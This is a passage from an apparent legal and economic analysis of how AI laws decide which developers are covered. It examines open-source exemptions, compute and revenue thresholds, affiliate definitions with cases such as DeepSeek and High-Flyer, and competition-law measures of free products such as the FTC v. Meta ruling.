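| Advertising company with a free chatbot | Yes, if people can get the weights without seeing advertisements | Probably, if it uses the model to bring people to its advertising | Yes for a chatbot that uses personal data for advertising, unclear for the free weights |

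The nonprofit has the strongest position. It could even argue that it has not placed the model on the market because it does not act commercially, so it would not need a copyright policy or a training summary either. That argument is weaker if the nonprofit releases a new model every few months and companies rely on its models.

The start-up depends most on the Commission's reading of monetization. Its customers can download the weights and run them elsewhere, so under the guidelines its hosting is an optional service. A court that read the recital more literally could decide that hosting is a paid service related to the model. The start-up would then need both sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative in the EU.

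The advertising company keeps the exemption even if it earns billions, because the test is whether it monetizes this model. It would lose the exemption if it removed the weights from the repository and offered the model only through its ad-supported chatbot. The same would happen if it required people to create an account before downloading and used their data to target advertisements.

If the same model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it would be above the systemic-risk threshold, so none of the developers could use the exemption. The three American state laws would still not apply, because they start at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all three would apply. If the advertising company were the only developer with revenue above $500 million, it would have heavier duties than the others.

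### Universities and the American federal draft

Some exemptions depend on who develops a model and for what purpose. New York's exemption for university research also covers Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing to research institutions in the state. Morrison Foerster notes that California's SB 53 has no such exemption. In New York, a university above the compute threshold could publish a frontier model for research without posting even the page of basic facts required of a start-up. Few universities can afford to train such a model now, but shared computing could allow more of them to do so.

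The AI Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it generally does not cover research on a model before the model reaches the market. The research exclusion is hard to combine with the open-source exemption. If a university limits its license to research, it strengthens its claim that the model serves only science, but the license no longer qualifies as open source. A license that permits every use does qualify, but it makes that claim harder to defend.

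In the United States, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act want to spare open-source developers from having to summarize their training data, a duty that the EU deliberately keeps for them. Their discussion draft would block AB 2013, the California law that requires these summaries. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so open-source developers and start-ups must comply along with the largest laboratories. The draft would limit transparency reporting to frontier developers and exempt "lower resourced organizations".

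This is a good argument for sparing small developers, but not all open-source developers are small. Nvidia publishes its weights and could easily afford to write a summary of its training data. The draft's compute and revenue thresholds serve the sponsors' aim better than an exemption for every open license would.

### What the EU's 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the definition of making a model available, the open-source exemption for models, or the duties for systemic risk, but it made two changes that matter to developers of open models.

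Companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must agree in writing with the suppliers of their AI models on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule will apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027, and the amendments allow fines for breaking it. It is unclear how a developer with no list of its users would make these agreements, except perhaps through the license.

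The other change, which has applied since December 2, 2026, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act generally exempts open-source AI systems (finished products rather than models), but not from its bans. A developer breaks the new rule if it releases a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the rule if it releases a system without reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the material without major technical changes. If people later get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recitals mention open-source release as a relevant factor, presumably because a developer can update its own website but not the copies on other people's computers.

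### The case for and against exempting open models

Supporters of an exemption point first to research. Scientists who want to study how a model works inside, or change it and measure the effect, need its weights. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI joined other organizations in warning that the proposals would create "impractical barriers" for open-source contributors. They asked lawmakers to clarify that building a model together and posting it in a public repository would not bring contributors under the Act. A project with contributors in many countries may have no lawyers, or even a legal entity that could hire one.

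The other main argument for an exemption is the cost of compliance, which burdens a small nonprofit as much as a small start-up. A nonprofit that charges nothing cannot raise its prices to recover that cost. This supports an exemption for poor developers, but an exemption based only on the license also helps rich ones.

The main argument against an exemption is that nobody can recall released weights. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but a provider of open weights can only delete the files from its own page. Anyone who already has a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

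Someone who removes a model's safeguards will rarely become responsible for the model under EU law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the change is significant, and the suggested threshold is one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, while removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that amount. The last opportunity for the law to require anyone to check the model for danger is therefore often before the original developer releases it.

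That is a strong reason not to exempt open models from safety testing before release, and the EU doesn't exempt those with systemic risk. It is a much weaker reason to require the paperwork that the exemption removes. An EU representative cannot retrieve the weights, and outsiders can test an open model whether or not its developer keeps a technical file. The harder cases are dangerous models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, but if it does so after the weights are public, the new duties come too late to prevent the release.

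## Counting the revenue of parent and sister companies

A revenue test can still cover a developer that sells nothing if the law also counts its affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois do. Without that rule, a company with $50 billion in sales could avoid the law by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary that gives models away.

The rule depends on what counts as control. All of a company's revenue counts if it controls the laboratory, but none does if it merely owns 20 percent.

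### Three definitions of an affiliate

California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The first phrase covers parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. The second covers a parent that owns the laboratory directly or through a chain of holding companies. The New York State Senate used the same words.

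Neither law defines control. US securities rules, which describe affiliates in almost the same language, define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. A court would probably use that definition. Under it, an investor with 15 percent of the votes might have control if many small shareholders hold the rest, while one with 40 percent might not if somebody else has 60. The definition reflects who actually runs a company, but a developer can't always tell from a list of shareholders whether the law covers it.

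Under the draft federal *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), one company controls another if it has at least 25 percent of the other's voting interests, can appoint a majority of its governing body, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence" over it. American banking law uses much the same three tests.

Setting the threshold at 25 percent of votes makes the test easier to apply, but four shareholders can each have 25 percent, and Ball's draft would treat all of them as controlling the company. If an investment firm has 25 percent of the votes in a laboratory and 30 percent in a supermarket chain, the laboratory and the supermarkets become affiliates. This does little harm in Ball's draft because it adds up users and spending on AI research, and the supermarkets have little of either. Under a revenue test, however, the supermarkets might add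 $40 billion to the laboratory's total. A drafter who wants to count revenue should therefore set the voting threshold well above 25 percent.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, defines affiliates more narrowly. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced it in July 2026 as part of their work on the Great American AI Act (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its upper tiers depend on both revenue and AI spending, including those of affiliates. The definition of an affiliate in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) omits the word "directly" and covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is controlled by the other entity or under common control with it "through such intermediary".

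### Direct ownership under the FRONTIER Act

Under this definition, a parent that owns the laboratory through a holding company is an affiliate. If the parent owns the laboratory's shares directly, there is no intermediary, so on a literal reading it is not an affiliate and its revenue does not count.

Sister companies are harder to classify. Suppose a parent directly owns both a laboratory and an online shop. Someone could argue that the parent is the intermediary between them. The shop's revenue would then count toward the laboratory's total, but the parent's would not.

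This is probably a drafting mistake, since Congress would have no obvious reason to exempt the simplest form of ownership. A court might correct it. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct owners. But courts usually apply definitions as written and are reluctant to supply a missing word when the penalty can reach $1 million per violation per day. A company could also exploit the literal reading by removing a holding company from its structure.

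Congress could fix this by writing "directly or through one or more intermediaries". It should do so before passing the bill, because Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill passed unchanged, a definition that may miss direct owners would replace one that clearly covers them.

The California Financial Code usefully excludes natural persons from its definition of an affiliate. An AI law that did the same would leave out a founder's own salary and dividends but still count the founder's other companies, because they are under common control with the developer. SB 53 has no such exclusion, and New York's definition of a person expressly includes individuals.

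### A laboratory and a fund group

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives it away, and earns $20 million a year from support contracts. An investment fund group earns $700 million a year in fees. If the group controls the laboratory, their combined revenue is $720 million, which exceeds SB 53's $500 million threshold and makes the laboratory a large frontier developer. If the group has 20 percent of the votes but no control, only the laboratory's own $20 million counts, even if the group paid for the whole training run.

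The table shows when the fund group would be an affiliate of the laboratory under each definition.

| The fund group's position | SB 53 | Ball's draft | FRONTIER Act, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of votes through a holding company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 percent of votes directly | Yes | Yes | No |
| 25 percent directly, while one other owner has 75 percent | Probably not | Yes | No |
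| 20 percent directly, with the right to appoint most of the board | Probably | Yes | No |
| 20 percent directly, with no other rights or influence | No | No | No |

The state laws also don't explain how to treat sales between affiliates. Suppose a laboratory sells $300 million of model access to its parent, which builds the model into products and sells them for $450 million. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $750 million. Consolidated accounts treat the group as one company, so they leave out the internal sale and show $450 million, which is below the threshold.

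### Meta and Alibaba

Group revenue is easy to check when the group's parent is a listed company. Meta, which published the Llama models, reported $164.5 billion in revenue for 2024, more than 300 times SB 53's threshold. It develops its models inside the company, so whether the law covers it hardly depends on the affiliate rule. Its accounts separate its apps from its headset business but do not show how much revenue comes from AI. Outsiders can therefore apply SB 53's test quickly but could not apply Anthropic's proposed test, which counts only AI revenue.

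Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. It reported revenue of 996 billion yuan, about $137 billion, for the year to March 2025. Because China restricts foreign ownership in some industries, Alibaba controls part of its business through contracts instead of shares. Its accounts include the companies it controls this way, and SB 53's open-ended idea of control probably covers them too, but a test based only on votes could miss them. Until 2022, China kept American inspectors from fully examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. Inspectors have since gained access, so Alibaba's total is about as reliable as a foreign regulator could hope for. A group test uses that total, so it doesn't require Qwen's own revenue, which is much harder to determine.

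### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, which has published the weights of some of its Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's revenue now counts toward xAI's total under SB 53. Elon Musk predicted that SpaceX would earn about $15.5 billion in 2025, so even a large error would not affect the result.

The merger probably made little difference to xAI's coverage, because Musk already controlled both companies, which made them affiliates. Their combined revenue would have been harder to prove before the merger, though, because nobody prepares consolidated accounts for all the companies one person controls. A regulator would have had to show that Musk controlled each company and then find the revenue of each.

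Whether Tesla counts as an affiliate of xAI is harder to decide. In 2024 a Delaware court found that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of his 2018 pay deal, with only about 22 percent of the shares. The state's Supreme Court later restored the pay package, and Delaware has since narrowed its definition of a controlling shareholder. The answer makes no practical difference for xAI, which is already far above the threshold, but it could determine whether a smaller laboratory crosses the threshold if its founder has a similar stake in a large company.

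### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Like the laboratory in the worked example, DeepSeek publishes its weights and until recently had very little revenue. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put DeepSeek's revenue at about 475 million yuan ($70 million) for January to July 2026. That was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, so the 2025 figure must have been around $7 million.

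DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, an investment firm that trades with mathematical models. High-Flyer manages more than 70 billion yuan and earned an average return of 56.6 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Aigazine estimates that the firm's revenue for that year would be more than $700 million if it charged typical hedge fund fees, about 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits. This is a guess, not a figure from the firm's accounts.

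Liang controls DeepSeek. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his direct and indirect stake at about 67 percent after the second funding round. The 31 outside investors in that round joined a partnership that owns DeepSeek shares instead of buying shares themselves, and Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the partnership, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

Liang's control of High-Flyer is harder to confirm from abroad. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder's High-Flyer ranks among China's top hedge-fund firms* (2026) describes the firm as "co-owned" by Liang, which does not show who holds the voting power. If Liang controls both companies, they are affiliates under SB 53. On these estimates, their combined revenue in 2025 was more than $700 million, so DeepSeek would then have been above the revenue threshold in 2026.

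That result could easily change. Aigazine reports that High-Flyer has not accepted outside money for years, so some of the estimated fees may be payments from the owners to their own firm, or may not exist. Fees also rise and fall with the market. At the same fee rates, a firm managing 70 billion yuan needs a return of about 19 percent to earn $500 million. With a return of 10 percent, it would earn about $310 million, and DeepSeek could drop below the threshold without any change to its models.

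For the revenue test to cover DeepSeek, the company would also have to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its V3 model, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of that. But its spending on AI infrastructure rose from about 1.2 billion yuan in 2025 to about 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information's figures, so later models may take much more compute to train.

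A planned stock market listing may soon provide better evidence. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). DeepSeek aimed to finish its financial reports by the end of December 2026, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. A prospectus would include DeepSeek's audited revenue and should identify the other companies that Liang controls. It need not include High-Flyer's accounts, so a foreign regulator might know that DeepSeek and High-Flyer are affiliates without knowing their combined revenue.

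### The Allen Institute for AI

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so control usually depends on who can appoint its board. Ball's definition explicitly covers the power to appoint a board, while SB 53 relies on the general meaning of control.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) must file a public Form 990, which lists its total revenue, directors and related organizations. The form does not show whether the board follows a large donor's wishes, which might amount to control.

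In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million in support for Ai2's open models, spread over five years. Even if all of it counted as revenue in one year, it would be well below the $500 million revenue threshold. Counting Nvidia's sales would put Ai2 over that threshold, but supporting a project does not by itself give Nvidia control of Ai2. Ai2 is also well below the compute threshold in SB 53. Its OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one-eightieth of that threshold.

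### Rich backers without control

An independent laboratory can have many wealthy investors whose revenue the affiliate rule does not count. If a dozen companies each own 8 percent of the laboratory, probably none of them controls it, so none would be an affiliate. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so investors who agree to vote together might count as one controlling owner, but a shared interest in the laboratory's success would not be enough.

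DeepSeek's investors show that a company can invest a large sum in a developer and gain little control over it. Tencent reportedly put in about 10 billion yuan in each of the two rounds. Its second investment went through a new partnership that appears to own about 17 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent's share of the partnership is under 10 percent, so that investment bought less than 2 percent of DeepSeek. 黄 reports that most investors in the first round had no votes. Tencent's annual revenue is more than 600 billion yuan, but none of it would count toward DeepSeek's.

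A revenue test can miss even the controlling owner's money. Liang may have put about 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) into the first round, according to 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). That is about four times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025, but it does not count as revenue because it is an investment. Group revenue is therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek can afford, even in a year when the test produces the right result.

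Partnerships with cloud companies raise a similar problem. Court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without votes or a board seat. Microsoft had about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company after its reorganization that October, enough to make Microsoft an affiliate under Ball's test if the shares carried equivalent votes. Anthropic and OpenAI earn enough to be covered on their own revenue. But if a laboratory with no sales receives $800 million of computing in return for 15 percent of its shares, without votes, the cloud company's revenue counts only if the contract gives that company control of the laboratory, such as the right to decide which models it trains. A right to host the finished model would probably not be enough.

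New York's act may exclude some state-backed laboratories and overstate the revenue of others. Its list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a government institute is neither a developer nor an affiliate. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which published the Falcon models, is a government research body and might therefore fall outside the act. A state-owned company is more likely to count as a person. If a government controls both a laboratory and an oil company, a literal reading makes the two affiliates and adds billions in oil sales to the laboratory's total. EU merger law avoids this with a test of whether a state-owned company makes its decisions independently. On the available evidence, the state does not control DeepSeek. 刘 reports that state capital supplied 27 percent of the money in the second round, which works out to about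 5 percent of the company.

### Restructuring to escape the test

A company could try to avoid the rule by separating from its laboratory. Suppose a company with $8 billion in sales gives the laboratory's shares to its own shareholders in December 2027 but keeps a contract to use every new model. The two companies stop being affiliates if the shares are spread among so many people that nobody controls both, but if a founder has most of the votes in each, they remain under common control and the separation doesn't avoid the rule.

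SB 53 counts the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding calendar year, but it is unclear whether this means the companies that were affiliates during 2027 or those that are still affiliates in 2028. Federal rules on which firms qualify as small businesses leave out a former affiliate's revenue for the whole period. That is reasonable for a firm seeking a government contract, but here it would let the laboratory escape the law immediately. An AI law could instead count every company that was an affiliate at any time in the past three years, though it would then cover some laboratories that have become truly independent.

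New York would give its regulator some of the evidence. A privately held large developer must list people who owned at least 5 percent of it in the previous five years, and large developers must file a new statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. But a laboratory that has already dropped below the threshold does not have to file, so the regulator would need to notice the separation in the earlier owner's statement.

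A group might also divide the training among its companies. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a sister company continues the training with another 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company used that much itself. A court might attribute all the work to the company that finished the model, since the law includes the original training run in the model's total. A drafter could remove the doubt by also counting affiliates' computing power together.

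### Small teams in large companies

Counting group revenue can also make a law cover too many developers. If revenue were the only test, the supermarket chain with its small model would need the same safety framework as a leading AI laboratory. SB 53's compute condition prevents this, because a model trained with 10²² FLOP used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold, however much its owner earns.

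The condition therefore lets a drafter define affiliates broadly without covering every large company that experiments with AI. This protection would weaken if training became cheap enough that ordinary business software used models above the threshold.

The condition does not protect a small team that has already built a frontier model. If the supermarket chain buys a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the start-up probably becomes a large frontier developer on the day of the purchase. This is reasonable if the law aims to find developers that can afford to comply, since the new owner can pay for the work. But the start-up still needs time to do it. The FRONTIER Act gives a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish its safety framework, while SB 53's framework duty has no such delay.

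## How competition law and economics measure markets without prices

Competition authorities were measuring free products long before anyone proposed a coverage test for AI. Search engines, messaging apps and social networks charge users nothing, but authorities still have to decide whether the companies that run them have market power. Authorities usually do this by identifying which products compete with each other and then calculating each company's share of sales. Neither step works in the usual way in a zero-price market, where users pay no money.

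### The price-rise test

To define a market, officials imagine that one company controls every version of a product. They ask whether it would make more money by raising the price slightly and keeping it there. The EU's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) normally uses an increase of 5 to 10 percent, and American courts often use 5 percent. Lawyers call this the SSNIP test, short for "small but significant non-transitory increase in price".

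In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia explains the test with pencils. If the only pencil maker in the world could profitably charge 5 percent more, pencils are a market of their own. If so many customers would switch to pens that the increase would be unprofitable, pencils and pens belong in the same market.

Whether a price increase is profitable depends on how much the company earns from each customer. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot that costs $8 a month per person to run, so the company makes $12 million a month before fixed costs. At $21, it makes $13 per subscriber and needs about 923,000 subscribers to earn the same amount, so the increase is profitable if fewer than 7.7 percent leave. If 10 percent leave, the company makes only $11.7 million, and officials have to widen the market to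 include the products that people switched to and run the test again.

The test doesn't work at a price of zero, because a 5 percent increase on zero is still zero. Officials could test a small fee instead, but even $1 a month is a big change from free, and many people would leave rather than enter their card details. In the Meta case, undisputed evidence suggested that users would leave if Facebook started charging. That doesn't prove that Facebook has strong competitors, because a company that earns its money from advertisers may have no reason to charge users even if it has a monopoly.

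Advertising also makes the calculation harder, because advertisers will pay less for space on a free service when users leave it. Officials therefore have to estimate how both groups will react at once.

Even for paid products, the test can mislead when a company is already dominant. A monopolist has usually raised its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers, so the test makes its market look bigger than it is. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case about wrapping materials. Officials can try to correct for it by estimating the price under competition. For a free product, they would instead have to estimate how good the product would be, or how few advertisements it would show, if it had competition.

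### Testing for worse quality or higher hidden costs

One way to define a market without prices is to consider how customers would respond to a small but lasting fall in quality, instead of a rise in price. In its case against Google over Android, the European Commission considered whether phone makers, users and app developers would abandon Android's app stores if the stores got slightly worse. The EU's General Court accepted this evidence in 2022 and decided that the Commission did not have to specify the exact size of the fall in quality. The Commission uses the test to think through which products are substitutes, and rarely calculates whether the fall in quality would be profitable. It concedes that quality is hard to quantify.

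Percentage drops in quality are particularly hard to interpret for AI. If a free chatbot's daily limit drops from 100 messages to 95, its quality falls by 5 percent by that measure, but most people never reach the limit. A 5 percent lower score on a coding test might make no difference to someone who uses the model for emails, while a company that writes software with it might have to switch to another model.

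In its case against Meta, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, failed to convince the court that the quality of Facebook and Instagram had fallen. The FTC argued that the apps showed more advertisements, scored lower in user surveys and neglected posts from friends. The court found that the advertisements had become more relevant, both apps had gained many features, and the surveys mostly measured what people thought of the company. Scores rose, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth.

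Another substitute is a small increase in what users give up instead of money, usually attention or personal data. Attention is easier to measure, since a company can show 21 advertisements an hour instead of 20. But people may barely react. Facebook users who saw no advertisements used the app only 7 percent more. The data users give up rarely increases in small steps, because a company either trains its models on people's conversations or does not.

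Surveys can put a money value on these terms. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which each person was asked six times to choose one of two imaginary AI plans or neither. The plans differed in their monthly price and in whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. From enough such choices, an economist can estimate how much people would pay to avoid each term, then test terms that are worse by the equivalent of, say, $1 a month.

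The weakness of this method is that people do not always act on the preferences they state. Facebook users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. But when Facebook showed some users 20 percent more of these posts and others 20 percent fewer, the time people spent on the app hardly changed.

Neither substitute works well for open-weight models. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot make their copies worse. Someone who runs the model on their own computer sees no advertisements and gives the developer no data, so a 5 percent increase in either is still zero. Officials could imagine a worse license or a weaker next version, but users could keep the version they have.

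### Free products in German and EU law

Section 18 of Germany's Competition Act provides that a market can exist even if a product is free (English translation at Gesetze im Internet). Cleary Gottlieb notes that Germany also added criteria in 2017 for judging market power in digital markets. They include whether a service becomes more useful as more people join it, whether people use several services side by side, how hard it is to switch, and who has access to important data.

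The EU reached the same position through its cases and then wrote it into the 2024 notice. According to the European Commission, a zero price may be part of a company's strategy for attracting users whom it can sell to advertisers, and does not mean there is no market. When a product has no price, officials look at what it does, what people use it for, what they have switched to in the past, and what makes switching difficult, including license terms.

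The notice also lists ways to calculate market shares without sales. The Commission counted active users when it reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, website visits in a case about Google's search engine, and downloads in the Android case. Other measures are time spent, the number of interactions and, in industries that depend on research, spending on research and development. The Commission finds the measures companies use in their own business particularly relevant. Such measures would also suit AI regulators, because a company has less reason to distort a number that its own managers rely on.

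### FTC v. Meta

The Meta ruling shows how much the choice of market and measure can matter. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, claiming it had illegally protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, and the FTC appealed in January 2026.

The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in a market for keeping up with friends. Meta argued that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. The apps were free, so the judge asked whether a company that owned both Facebook and Instagram would profit by making them about 5 percent worse than they would be under competition. Nobody had measured this directly, so he had to rely on evidence about what people switched to when the apps became less attractive or unavailable.

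The judge thought the best evidence came from an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta. List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones and then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Their time on the app fell by about two-thirds. List compared where the freed time went with how people had spent their time before, since someone who already spent 10 percent of the day on YouTube might spend 10 percent of any extra time there too. People who gave up Instagram time moved 2.7 times as much of it to TikTok as that pattern would predict, 2.5 times as much to YouTube and 2.4 times as much to Facebook.

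Outages and bans also suggested that people use Instagram as a substitute for TikTok. After India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Instagram there rose by 150 percent within nine months, compared with about 25 percent in a weighted average of similar countries. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58 or 72 percent more time on Instagram, depending on the data source.

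The US District Court for the District of Columbia acknowledged that none of this was a true price-rise test. A ban removes a product instead of making it slightly worse, and the payments lasted only four weeks. But the judge found the pattern clear enough to put TikTok and YouTube in the market, although he called YouTube's inclusion more debatable. Meta's share depended on that decision and on the measure:

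| Market and data source | Time spent | Monthly users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TikTok and YouTube | About 30% | Not given | Not given |
| With TikTok only, FTC's expert | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| With TikTok only, outside data Meta uses | 42% | Not given | 56% |

American courts have generally required a market share of at least 65 to 75 percent before they infer a monopoly, so Meta would have won on any of these figures. The choice of figure would have mattered more in Germany, where a company with a 40 percent share is presumed dominant unless it can show otherwise.

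The judge preferred time spent to user counts because most Americans use several of these apps, so counting users pushes every app toward a similar share. If someone spends two minutes on Instagram and two hours on TikTok, a user count also counts that person equally for both. Time spent is biased too, because watching a video takes longer than looking at a photo, so he checked the result against user counts.

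User counts overlap in the same way for AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which Americans who use AI chatbots used 2.6 products on average. About 81 percent used ChatGPT, 55 percent Gemini, 19 percent Claude and 16 percent Grok, which total 171 percent. Time is a worse measure for AI than for social media because a better model may finish sooner, and an AI agent can work for hours unattended. The number of tokens a model processes is probably a closer equivalent.

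Consumer surveys can also miss open models almost completely. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* found that at most about 1 percent of respondents named DeepSeek as their main assistant, and fewer than half had heard of it. Yet open-weight models processed 69 percent of tokens by June 2026 on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, according to the venture investor Tunguz. OpenRouter's customers are not typical users, but they include companies whose own customers may never learn which model they are using.

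### Merger thresholds based on price

Companies usually have to tell competition authorities about a merger only if their revenue exceeds certain thresholds. WhatsApp's sales were too low to meet Germany's thresholds, even though Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for the company in February 2014. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users at the time, but its revenue the year before was only about $10 million.

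Germany responded in 2017 with a threshold based on the price of the deal, and Austria introduced a similar one. A German deal that falls short of the ordinary revenue test must still be notified if it meets four conditions:

- The companies together have more than €500 million in worldwide revenue.
- One of them has more than €50 million in revenue in Germany, but neither the target nor any other company involved has more than €17.5 million there.
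- The deal is worth more than €400 million.
- The target has substantial operations in Germany.

The purchase price is useful evidence because a buyer who pays €400 million for a company with few sales must expect to gain something valuable, such as technology, users or the removal of a rival. The law firm Noerr reports about 130 cases under these thresholds, mainly in technology and pharmaceuticals.

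### Microsoft and Inflection

In 2024 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, applied the threshold to Inflection, an AI start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Without buying the company, Microsoft hired almost all of its staff in March 2024, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* from Britain's competition authority, the CMA.

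The European Commission looked at the Microsoft/Inflection deal first, after seven requests. It stopped in September 2024, following the EU Court of Justice's judgment in another merger case, Illumina/Grail (Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*). The Bundeskartellamt then had to decide whether it could review the deal itself.

The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) concluded that the hiring, the license and the related financing agreements together amounted to a takeover, even though no shares in Inflection changed hands. Inflection did not meet the ordinary test for revenue in Germany, as Clifford Chance (2024) explains, but the deal was worth more than €400 million. It did not meet the last condition for review, which is that the company operates in Germany. The authority's guidance uses monthly active users to judge this for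 digital companies, LexBlog notes, and Pi had too few there.

Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, has since proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a company's future operations in Germany. A government draft from July 2026 includes part of this proposal. Under the draft, it would be enough for the target to be expected to have significant activity in Germany within two years, according to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The authority had preferred a test of the deal's impact in Germany, which it considered more practical.

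The two-year forecast might not have changed the result for Inflection. Microsoft had hired the people who could have made Pi popular, so an official would have had little reason to predict that the chatbot would grow after the deal. Under a test of impact, the official could have counted what Microsoft planned to do in Germany with Inflection's staff and technology.

### What people would accept to give up free AI

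Economists can also try to measure the value of a free product directly, by offering people money to stop using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the answers to draw a curve showing the share of users who would keep access at each price.

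Half of users would have accepted about $11 to go without the tools for a month. The mean was $124.50, because a minority valued them very highly. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult American users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. The researchers compare this with the roughly $14 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. On these figures, American users alone gain about 12 times as much as the companies earn from all consumers.

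Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson similarly estimated that AI was worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024, against revenue of about $7 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

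These totals depend heavily on a few people's answers. Twelve percent of the March respondents refused even $500, so the researchers had to cap the value of a month's use at that amount. If we work back from the published mean and median, raising the cap to $1,000 would increase the mean to about $200, and removing it would make the curve's mean infinite. Using the median instead of the mean would reduce the total to about $16 billion. The offers were also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to live with their choices.

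A more serious problem for regulators is that the survey valued all AI tools together. If ChatGPT disappeared, many of its users would move to Gemini or Claude and lose little. The researchers found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, and suggest that the typical user may see the tools as close substitutes. To value a single developer's model, they would have to ask how much people would accept to give up only that model. Even then, they would miss people who use an open model inside another company's app without knowing it.

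### Multiplying usage by a price

The other approach is to value free use as if somebody had paid for it. Suppose people process 10 trillion tokens a month with a free model, and a similar paid model costs $0.50 per million tokens. That use would be worth $5 million a month, or $60 million a year. At that price, a developer would need about 83 trillion tokens a month to reach the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53.

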